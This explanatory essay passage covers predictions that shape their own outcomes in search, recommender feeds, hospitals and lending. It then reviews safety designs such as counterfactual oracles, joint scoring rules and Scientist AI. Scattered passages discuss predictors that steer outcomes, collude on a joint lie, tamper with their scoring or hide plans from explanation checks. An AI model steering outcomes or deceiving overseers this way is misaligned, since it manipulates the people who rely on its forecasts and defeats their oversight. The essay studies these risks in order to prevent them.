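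Google's first result received 43% of clicks when it stayed in its usual place. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell by 44%, to 24%. When the extension moved it down two places, its share fell by 63%, or 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over these participants' clicks on the top result is at least 0.27.

Advertisements and shopping boxes added to the effect. On searches that normally included a shopping box, about 3% of the total, the box alone reduced clicks on the first result by 23%. The box, the advertisements and a drop of one place together reduced them by 66%.

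The top result received the most clicks in every arrangement the researchers tried. A search company that checked its ranking by whether people clicked the top result most would therefore have found support for every arrangement. But Google's own first choice received more clicks at the top than other results did when the extension put them there, so Google's ranking also reflected what people wanted.

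The researchers recruited participants personally and told them the purpose of the study, so they may not be typical users. But in its case against Google, the European Commission used British data and reported a similar effect for a drop of two places. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service by displaying it in prominent boxes and moving rival services down the results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

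Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt use a hypothetical rival to estimate how large such power might be. Suppose 80% of the rival's visitors come through Google, and 70% of those come when the rival is among the top two results. If the rival would lose 53% of those clicks after a change to the page (the 66% loss, reduced by a fifth to allow for the second position), Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 of the rival's visitors, or about 30%. In the real case, Google decided to change the algorithm, so the case is not evidence that a ranking model had acquired a goal.

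### Experiments on real feeds

The search experiment measured influence but not feedback, because the extension was separate from the systems that Google trains. Luo and colleagues studied an experiment inside a working recommender, where users' reactions could affect what it later displayed.

In spring 2022, the Chinese platform ran a week-long campaign to discourage people from staying up late. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos reminding viewers to go to sleep. The platform randomly chose 10% of its users and, between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., added a small bonus to the score of these videos in their feeds. The bonus stopped for each user after one reminder appeared. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the users chosen for the bonus received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others.

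The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign, and use stayed higher for weeks after the bonus ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely offered them celebrity videos, so it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The reminders produced new evidence, and the recommender began to offer more similar videos. If this is right, the low forecasts had limited the evidence against them, as the forecast about trains did.

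The random assignment shows that the campaign caused the increase, but how it did so is less certain. The bonus had ended, so it can't have caused the later increase directly. Some users might have formed a new habit, though the shift in their feeds towards related videos suggests that the recommender had changed too. Nobody planned this result, and there is no sign that the recommender had selected its predictions to produce it.

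A feed algorithm can also change people in ways that last after it is turned off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, for about seven weeks in 2023. At the time, users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of these feeds, regardless of which one they had used before.

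Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more and became more conservative in some of their views. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalties did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no comparable effect on political views.

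The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Among former users of the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People who later turn the algorithm off keep following the accounts they found through it, so the algorithm's earlier recommendations still affect their chronological feed. This explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues could adjust for age, education and similar characteristics, but not for personality.

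The study also included an audit of the feeds. Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations accounted for 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological feed, while political activists accounted for 27.3% and 21.5% respectively. An audit of this kind can establish what an algorithm promotes, but researchers need a randomised comparison to find out how that affects people.

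The results also complicate testing for influence by turning a predictor off and seeing whether anything changes. An earlier study did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election and found no effect on political attitudes. If people keep the habits and contacts they acquired through a feed, it may have influenced them even if turning it off changes nothing.

### Prognoses that help to bring about deaths

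Doctors use forecasts to decide whom to treat, so a mistake can do more harm than a poor video recommendation. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the example of a model that predicts a patient will probably die. Her doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and focus on her comfort, and she dies. The model's prediction is then counted as correct, even if she would have lived with treatment.

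van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this can happen to a whole group of patients without lowering the model's measured accuracy. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to keep it for the patients who are likely to live longest. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the very patients it helped.

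This example uses invented figures to illustrate the effect. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive for six months. Without it, 60% of the first group still survive, but only 20% of the second do. The hospital now treats only patients whose forecast chance of surviving six months is above 50%, and later retrains the model on the new records.

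| | Everyone treated | Model in use | Model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Actual survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths within six months, all 200 patients | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average Brier penalty | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The *AUC* is a standard measure of how well a model separates patients who survive from those who don't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

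Twenty more patients die, yet both measures of accuracy improve. The AUC rises because the patients with the worse prognosis now do even worse, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. Before retraining, somebody could notice a problem by checking the forecasts for fast-growing tumours, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% of patients survived. After retraining, the forecast is 20%, which matches the survival rate exactly, so the check no longer reveals a problem and these patients stay below the threshold for treatment.

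Like the bank's model whose forecasts pushed up the default rate, this one does harm without having a goal.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result for a simple setting. The model divides patients by a single yes-or-no feature, and doctors treat those whose forecast probability is above a threshold. Before the model, they treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely for either group, the AUC can't fall when the model comes into use. When the outcome is survival, this covers any treatment that helps some patients and harms none. The model is nevertheless harmful if it leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a group it would have helped.

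The result doesn't depend on how well the model predicted outcomes in the old records. Excellent test results at other hospitals would not rule out harm either. In simulations, harmful models of this kind appeared without unusually large treatment effects, and some had an increase in AUC of more than 0.1.

Whether a rise in AUC is good news depends on whom doctors treated before. In this simple setting, there are four possibilities:

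| Patients treated under the model | Earlier practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy hospital in the top row is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't identify a real hospital where a model has done this. But some doctors use prognostic scores to avoid treating patients who are expected to do badly. The paper's example is the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer.

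### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast that leads to effective treatment can look like a failure. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict which patients will return to hospital soon after going home. If nurses follow up with high-risk patients and solve their problems early, many of the predicted readmissions never happen.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of readmission and another 100 a 10% risk, and both forecasts would be correct if the hospital did nothing. Follow-up calls then cut the high-risk group's actual risk to 10%. The calls prevent 30 readmissions, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.50, no better than guessing. This example matches the bottom row of the table, where a fall means a benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might withdraw such a model because its accuracy had dropped.

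Retraining could cause the same harm less visibly. The two groups look the same in the new records, so the retrained model predicts a 10% risk for everyone. If the hospital calls only patients above 20%, it will stop calling anyone until the model is next retrained. No forecast for the first group stays correct, as with the doctor who treated every patient above a threshold.

Researchers often check calibration as well, by comparing forecast risks with actual rates. This check would reveal the readmission model's error but not whether the error was good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after doctors start using it, it has made no useful difference to treatment. If a group's forecast matched its outcomes before and still does, its outcomes haven't changed, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or the change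 had no effect.

The theorem applies to a single fixed model. A retrained model can be harmful yet perfectly calibrated on both the records it was fitted to and later ones, because the harm began with an earlier version and continued. The radiotherapy model in its final state is an example.

Even a hospital's first model learns from data influenced by earlier forecasts. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) points out that most clinical models learn from records that include patients who already received the treatment in question. If doctors have long recognised a dangerous condition and treated it well, its patients may have a good survival rate. A model could then rate them as low risk, and a hospital that treated only high-risk patients would stop the care that had kept them alive.

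### Why ordinary records cannot isolate a forecast's effect

The effect of treatment was known in the invented hospital, but with real records, as with house prices, researchers have to separate a forecast's effect from the effect of the facts it is based on. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that this can be impossible to do from such records, however many there are.

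Suppose a lender's model adds 3 percentage points to an applicant's predicted risk of default for each payment she has missed in the past. The lender finds that actual defaults also rise by 3 points for each missed payment, so the forecasts are perfectly accurate. There are at least two explanations:

- Missed payments are a sign of money trouble that adds 3 points to the risk, and the forecast has no effect.
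- The money trouble adds only 1.5 points. The forecast leads the lender to charge more interest, and each point of predicted risk adds another half a point, which makes up the other 1.5.

Both explanations fit every record equally well, because everyone with the same number of missed payments received the same forecast. But they imply different results if the lender changes its model. Suppose a new model added only 1.5 points to the forecast for each missed payment. Defaults would still rise by 3 points per missed payment if forecasts have no effect, but by only 2.25 points if they do.

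More records of the same kind don't help. In a simulation with 200,000 people, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues gave a learning algorithm the personal features and the earlier forecasts. It attributed the whole outcome to the forecasts and did badly once the forecasts changed. An algorithm that ignores forecasts also makes errors when a new model replaces the old one. If each point of forecast adds half a point to the outcome, and the new forecasts differ from the old ones by 10 points, its predictions will be off by 5 points.

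To separate the two effects, researchers need similar people to receive different forecasts. The most direct method is to add random variation to the forecasts, and even a little was enough in the simulations. This is often unacceptable. For example, regulators would not let a bank set interest rates at random to see who defaults. The study of Zillow's house-price estimates used updates to the algorithm instead of random variation.

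A cut-off can provide another comparison. If a hospital calls every patient with a predicted risk above 20%, patients at 19.9% and 20.1% are almost alike, but only those at 20.1% get a call. A difference in their readmission rates is probably due to the call. Without further assumptions, this comparison applies only to patients near the cut-off and gives little evidence about those at 5% or 60%.

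Researchers can sometimes use the shape of the forecasts instead. If they know that default risk, apart from any effect of the forecasts, rises in a straight line with missed payments, but the model's forecasts follow a curve, then a matching curve in the defaults must come from the forecasts. This inference depends on the straight-line assumption, which the records alone can't confirm.

All these methods except full randomisation by the researchers require a record of the forecast each person received. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues find that such records are scarce in the datasets researchers normally use. Their analysis also assumes that one person's forecast doesn't affect anybody else. That assumption fails in traffic, where sending one driver a different forecast has almost no effect on congestion, but sending it to every driver may fill a road.

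### Judging a predictor already in use

A predictor that is highly accurate after deployment may therefore have no influence on outcomes, as in weather forecasting, or may cause the outcomes it predicts. If its accuracy falls, the world may have changed, the model may have been poor, or people may have used its warnings to prevent the outcomes it predicted.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that American and European medical regulators nevertheless focus mainly on predictive performance when discussing how to monitor such models. Hospitals could compare patients' outcomes before and after introducing a model, but other changes in care at the same time could account for any difference. The researchers recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen doctors access to the model, then compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. In the radiotherapy example, such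 a trial would detect the extra deaths even though the AUC had improved.

They also recommend predicting what would happen under each possible treatment. Such a model would forecast 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours, and 60% either way for slow-growing ones. The hospital would then know which patients radiotherapy helps. To fit the model, researchers need good randomised trials, or records detailed enough to account for everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

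## Designs that keep a forecast's effects out of its training

A randomised trial can reveal that a predictor harms patients, but only after the harm has begun. Several researchers have tried to design predictors with no incentive to steer outcomes. Because people want forecasts in order to act on them, these designs leave the forecast's influence in place and try to keep the results of those actions out of training, or to ensure that steering doesn't improve the predictor's score.

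### Scoring only forecasts that nobody has seen

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose the *counterfactual oracle*. The oracle answers a question, and a random draw then decides whether anyone gets to read the answer. Usually people read it, and the oracle receives a reward of zero whatever happens next. Occasionally the system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*. If F is the quantity in question, o the answer and S a proper scoring rule, then

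reward = S(F, o) after an erasure, and 0 otherwise

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads o, and in those cases o can't affect F. This restores the assumption behind proper scoring rules, so the oracle does best to report the value it expects F to have if the answer stays hidden. Published answers can still influence events. A newspaper's forecaster could still cause a bank run, for example, but a run that follows a published forecast would never count towards its score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of causes and effects, in which the state of the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong adapts the method to a system that has no reward and only predicts how a sequence continues.

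Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because the company then earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and only a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

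The oracle is therefore wrong about the world its readers live in. In *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong concedes that the oracle's answers might mean nothing real to us. For some questions, though, the useful forecast is the one that describes what would happen if nobody saw it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that help them prevent the predicted harm. For example, after the hospital that phoned high-risk patients retrained its model on all its records, the model rated those patients as low risk and the calls stopped. A model trained only on patients whose forecasts stayed hidden would have kept forecasting a 40% risk.

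Hiding a forecast can harm the patient it is about. If the hospital hides the forecasts for 5 of its 100 high-risk patients, those five get no call, and it should expect 1.5 extra readmissions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which forecasts are erased only inside the oracle's model of the world. No real patient then goes without a warning, but the accuracy of the answers depends on how well the model predicts what happens when nobody is warned.

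### Oracles that learn from one another

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If people read the second oracle's answer, the first oracle will learn to forecast a world in which people have read that answer.

Competing firms could easily make this mistake without noticing. Suppose two firms forecast the same company's profit, each hides a random 5% of its forecasts, and investors react to either firm's forecast in the way described above. When one firm's forecast is hidden, the other's is still public 95% of the time. If both firms keep retraining on their own hidden cases, their forecasts for the company that would have earned 6 will settle at about 10, close to the self-fulfilling figure of 10.5. This happens even though neither oracle gains by distorting its answer in the hidden cases, which nobody reads, because each firm has removed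 its own oracle's effect from its training data but not the other's. The firms could prevent this by hiding their forecasts on the same occasions, but they would have to cooperate.

### What the random draw does not cover

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the design in machine-learning terms. The model keeps learning while in use, and a random draw after each answer decides whether that answer is shown to people or hidden and used for training. The model therefore can't vary its answers according to whether people will read them, as a model trained only on historical records could. If it distorted its answers in ways that manipulate readers, it would also distort some of the hidden ones, and training would penalise those distortions.

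Alex Turner objected in the comments that the computer that calculates the score is part of the physical world, so a capable system might tamper with it. Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't optimise for tampering, and that the real question was what goal the network had learned. Wei Dai added that a network that had learned the goal of making its answer match the outcome might try to change the outcome. The design needs a network that has this goal but acts as if it couldn't influence the outcome, and he thought this was a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce. A participant in the discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* also thought it might be hard to give an oracle a goal that concerned only the question in front of it.

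Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle's influence instead of its feedback, by making it choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe to read. The oracle is still scored on answers that people have seen, so Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where naming a possibility could make it likely. For example, an oracle asked which bank will fail next could cause a run on a bank by naming it.

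### Making predictors compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* keeps both influence and feedback but removes the incentive to steer outcomes. Its main example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast is correct for these patients, and retraining moves the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that maximised its score would report exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the care, so 90% of these patients would die. Its expected Brier penalty would be 0.13, compared with 0.41 for a report slightly above 70%.

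As with the doctor choosing between two treatments, asking for separate forecasts with and without the extra care doesn't solve the problem. If the forecaster honestly reports a 20% risk of death with care and 90% without, the unit gives the care and the expected penalty is 0.16. If it instead falsely reports 95% with care, the unit withholds the care and the expected penalty falls to 0.09, because death without care is easier to predict than survival with it.

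The remedy is to score each forecaster on how much better it does than its rivals. With two forecasters, A's score is B's penalty minus A's own. Both face the same actual chance q, so the part of the expected Brier penalty that reflects the event's own uncertainty, q(1 − q), cancels:

A's expected score = (B's forecast − q)² − (A's forecast − q)²

Steering helps a predictor by making q(1 − q) smaller, but it no longer helps A because it helps B just as much. Context swapping relied on a similar effect, since when a learner made the next round easier, a rival got the benefit.

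The unit also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In the main version, it considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. In the table, both forecasters correctly report that the risk is 90% if the unit gives no extra care, but they may lie about the risk with extra care.

| Forecast risk with extra care | Does the unit give the care? | A's penalty | B's penalty | A's score |
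|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B say 20% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| A says 95%, B says 20% | Yes | 0.72 | 0.16 | −0.56 |
| A and B say 95% | No | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

In the last row, the forecasters have together persuaded the unit not to give the care. This joint lie is not stable, because either forecaster could switch to the honest 20%. The unit would then give the care, and the honest forecaster would gain 0.56 points at the other's expense. A forecaster would also lose points by exaggerating in the other direction. If A claimed that nobody would die without extra care, the unit would believe A and not give it, 90% of these patients would die, and A would lose 0.81 points to B.

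*Joint Scoring Rules* proves a general version of this for two or more forecasters and any strictly proper rule that treats all outcomes alike. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster gains by changing only its own report, and in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action she most prefers. A companion theorem shows that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve both results whatever she prefers, so incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

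The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and cares only about its score. The forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest only about the action the decision maker takes. She can extend this incentive to other actions by choosing at random among those she finds acceptable.

Her list of actions must also be detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecaster can still influence what he orders, for example by predicting that he won't enjoy the meal, so that he picks something cheap. A longer list fixes this, and she can search it by repeated halving, so a thousand actions take about ten comparisons. If the list still omits a way that a forecast can affect the outcome, competition might even make things worse, because a forecaster could profit by causing a surprise that its rival had not allowed for, as the economist in the Predict-O-Matic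 story feared.

The paper tests the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training procedure included the effect of each forecast on the decision, to encourage steering. Models trained without competition became accurate about the chosen action but inaccurate about the others, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy and her results kept improving.

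Competition also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer. Competing against an exact copy of the model worked about as well as removing the influence term from the training signal, because the two methods make nearly the same adjustments. Competition reduced steering faster and by more when the rivals' forecasts differed slightly.

These were small networks trained from scratch, whereas large language models first learn from huge amounts of existing text. In the comments on *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Rubi Hudson, who developed the method, agrees that the method is hard to fit into that first stage. But Hudson also doubts that a model trained only on data its predictions can't affect would learn incentives that carry over to cases where its predictions matter to the outcome, which would mean that a safe predictor needs some experience of real decisions.

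### Scientist AI and its own influence

Scientist AI avoids live feedback altogether. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then loses it on purpose. To avoid giving a predictor an incentive to make its forecasts come true, Bengio and colleagues would train it on a fixed dataset. The training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions must not depend on what happens when people act on its answers, or on what anyone expects or wants to happen. They call this *consequence-invariant* training.

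The design is also meant to keep the predictor from copying people's goals. Before training, software would rewrite most text as a record of who said what. The sentence "The Earth is flat" would then be evidence about its author, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. For the same reason, training would start from a network with random parameters rather than an existing language model.

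The predictor can still forecast its own influence. Bengio and colleagues treat the number that the system publishes as a separate variable from the predictor's estimate. The predictor can then answer "How likely is a run if the system publishes 90%?" in the same way as a question about the effects of an interest-rate cut. In causal notation, the published number q is written as do(q), meaning that something outside the model sets it. This matters because a forecast can also be evidence. If a well-informed analyst publishes 90%, the bank was probably in trouble already, but a 90% set by outside code is not evidence about the bank's past and affects only what happens next. During training, a stop-gradient like the one described earlier prevents the effects of published numbers from adjusting the predictor.

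The counterfactual oracle loses accuracy because it makes predictions about a world that doesn't contain it. Some critics expect the same of Scientist AI, but the objection applies less to a predictor that can answer questions about its own published forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem whether such a predictor would answer them correctly. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that ordinary records can be compatible with both a large effect of forecasts and none at all. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts change outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset. They also require the predictor to assume that past causes will work the same way in future. It could then learn from how depositors reacted to earlier forecasters, though depositors might trust a machine far more than they trusted economists.

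### Choosing between correct forecasts

In the example of the newspaper and the bank, the predictor would supply the response function, and separate code would search it for figures that stay correct after publication, finding 10%, 60% and 90%. Bengio and colleagues would let this code choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit. For example, if the rule were to prefer the figure with the lowest predicted risk of harm, the code would publish 10%.

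If no forecast would be correct, the code can publish the one with the smallest error. For the doctor who treats everyone with a forecast risk of 20% or more, a forecast of 20% would be wrong by 10 points and one of 19.9% by 10.1 points, so the patient would get treatment because of a 0.1-point difference in error.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing a figure without considering the consequences, such as by picking the least committal one. The choice would still affect the chance of a run. If the least committal figure is the one closest to 50%, the newspaper would publish 60%, and a bank that might have faced a 10% chance of a run would face a 60% chance. Choosing at random among the three figures would give an average chance of 53%.

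When code picks 10% because fewer banks fail that way, it chooses a forecast for its effects, so the complete system has a goal even if the predictor doesn't. Bengio and colleagues accept this and say that the outside code is intentionally sensitive to consequences. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* argues that when forecasts affect outcomes, practical and factual questions become entangled and it becomes ambiguous what counts as an accurate prediction. If three figures would all be correct, accuracy can't determine which to publish, so whoever writes the rule has to decide. The design gives the system a goal that people can read and dispute, instead of one hidden in a network's parameters.

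The audit covers only the rule, though, and the numbers the rule compares still come from the network. If the network wrongly predicted that publishing 10% would lead to a 30% chance of a run, the code would reject 10% as inconsistent and publish 60% instead. An error like this could change the outcome even if everyone agreed that the rule was good.

The outside code can also withhold an answer. It queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the system publishes the answer and if it publishes nothing, then withholds the answer if publishing raises the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a 55% chance of success but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

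This approach treats silence as the safe option, which makes sense for questions about toxins but not for hurricane warnings. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Silence can also influence people. If a newspaper published a figure for every bank but one, the omission might lead that bank's depositors to start a run.

### A test for favouring outcomes

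Bengio and colleagues also try to define mathematically what it means for a predictor not to favour any outcome. They consider ways of relabelling future events that leave both the past and the predictor's starting assumptions unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for all future tosses of a fair coin. A predictor meets their definition if it always gives the same answer to a question before and after relabelling.

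In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. If a published forecast gives a step to the right a probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor judged only on accuracy could therefore push the marker in either direction. The test compares each position with its mirror image across zero. To pass, a predictor that forecasts 75% at position 3 must forecast 25% at position −3.

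| Predictor | Forecast at −3 | Forecast at 3 | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers towards 5 | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steers towards 0 | 75% | 25% | Yes |
| Always forecasts 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |

The second predictor steers as strongly as the first but passes the test, because its target is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this limit. They also prove that the ideal predictor, which combines their starting assumptions with the dataset exactly as probability theory requires, passes. A network partway through training almost certainly fails, so they ask only that the training process treat mirror-image predictors alike. They concede that this is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they have not yet worked out exactly how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

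### The bound on dangerous predictors

Their main theorem concerns predictors whose answers would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, even after the outside code has withheld the answers it considers risky. It states that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The two factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into groups with nearly equal loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the networks are still random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply a group's share. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in each group, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times as common, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most 1 in 10,000.

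The proof shows that, within each group, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad times R_shell, so the average over all groups can't be higher. Whether this bound is useful depends on the two factors being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but don't prove.

They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for harm and wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a group made any given error, and the errors were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

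But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If one misconception about what upsets people produced all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. According to the paper's own appendix, its estimate can collapse if the dangerous errors lie in the directions along which predictors with similar losses vary most.

Bengio has also argued that predictors with goals fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. Their rarity alone doesn't show that training will avoid them, since accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks and training still finds them. The theorem therefore compares predictors with similar losses and needs C_bad. The argument for a small C_bad is that no training signal points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

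Nobody can currently compute either factor. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not confirm the claim. The safety argument also assumes that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the outside code.

The argument covers only harms that a single ordinary mistake is unlikely to cause. One published figure can start a bank run, so a newspaper would have to rely on the code that chooses the figure, not on the theorem.

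Some critics expect hidden optimisation to defeat any such design, because selecting networks for accuracy might favour one that predicts well in order to achieve another goal. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that this problem is easier to solve for predictive models than in any other case its authors know of, because prediction is such a simple objective.

In Scientist AI, a second component proposes written statements that might explain a forecast, and the predictor estimates how likely each is. Bengio and colleagues expect a hidden plan either to appear in these explanations or to make the forecasts less accurate. They admit that a network could encode beliefs that never appear in words, so this method solves only part of the problem.

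### Influence that returns in the next dataset

All these arguments apply to a single training run. A predictor trained on a fixed dataset goes out of date, so its developers will eventually want to train a successor on newer records. Bengio and colleagues allow outcomes that follow a published forecast to enter a larger dataset for a later run, as ordinary observations. Each predictor's forecasts therefore help shape its successor's training data, even though no run rewards a predictor for changing its own dataset.

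In the simplest case, this is ordinary retraining with long gaps between rounds. The bank that began by predicting 8% defaults and ended up causing 20% could also reach 20% with a new Scientist AI each round, if each one took the latest default rate as a fact about borrowers, even though no step would have selected that rate.

Scientist AI could do better than the bank's model if the dataset recorded which forecasts earlier generations of the predictor had published, because a new predictor could then attribute some of the defaults to those forecasts. To do this, it would again need the forecasts to vary somewhat, or other evidence about their effects.

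Retraining selects for models that steer outcomes when one generation's live results determine what the next generation is like. A commenter on Wei Dai's post described an extreme version, in which an algorithm leaves a model unchanged whenever it succeeds at the current task and replaces all its parameters with random ones whenever it fails. Eventually, the surviving model will be one whose behaviour keeps leading to success in later tasks, even though the algorithm only checks the current one. Developers run a slow version of this algorithm when they keep a design while its forecasts do well and scrap it when its forecasts disappoint.

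The rules for Scientist AI forbid choosing between versions by their results after deployment, but Bengio and colleagues state those rules for one run at a time. Suppose a company deploys two designs and later compares their old forecasts with the outcomes, which are now part of the new dataset. This comparison favors whichever design made its own outcomes easier to predict, even though it looks like an ordinary accuracy test because the dataset is already fixed. To prevent this, the rules would have to cover the whole series of runs, including decisions that people make between them.

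How fast such selection works depends on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. Suppose one design publishes the honest 63.3% for the biased coin, while another exaggerates to 70%. The exaggerating design's expected penalty is only 0.0022 lower, so developers would need about 43,000 tosses with each design before the expected difference was twice its standard error. For the newspaper's bank, a report of 100% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest 10%, so about 340 forecasts from each design would meet the same standard. A laboratory that compares its yearly models on a few dozen questions would mostly be selecting for luck, but a platform that makes millions of forecasts a day could detect even the smaller difference.

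Customers could make the same selection without any developer intending it. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists economic competition among the pressures that might lead to steering. If customers prefer the firm with the best record, a firm whose forecasts happen to bring about the outcomes they predict will attract more customers, even if every firm follows the rules in its own training.

To limit the problem, developers could borrow from the counterfactual oracle by hiding a random share of each generation's forecasts and comparing designs only on those. A design could not then improve its results by influencing outcomes, as long as its published forecasts did not affect the hidden cases. This would again mean withholding warnings from some people who need them. Customers could also still choose between firms based on the forecasts they had seen.
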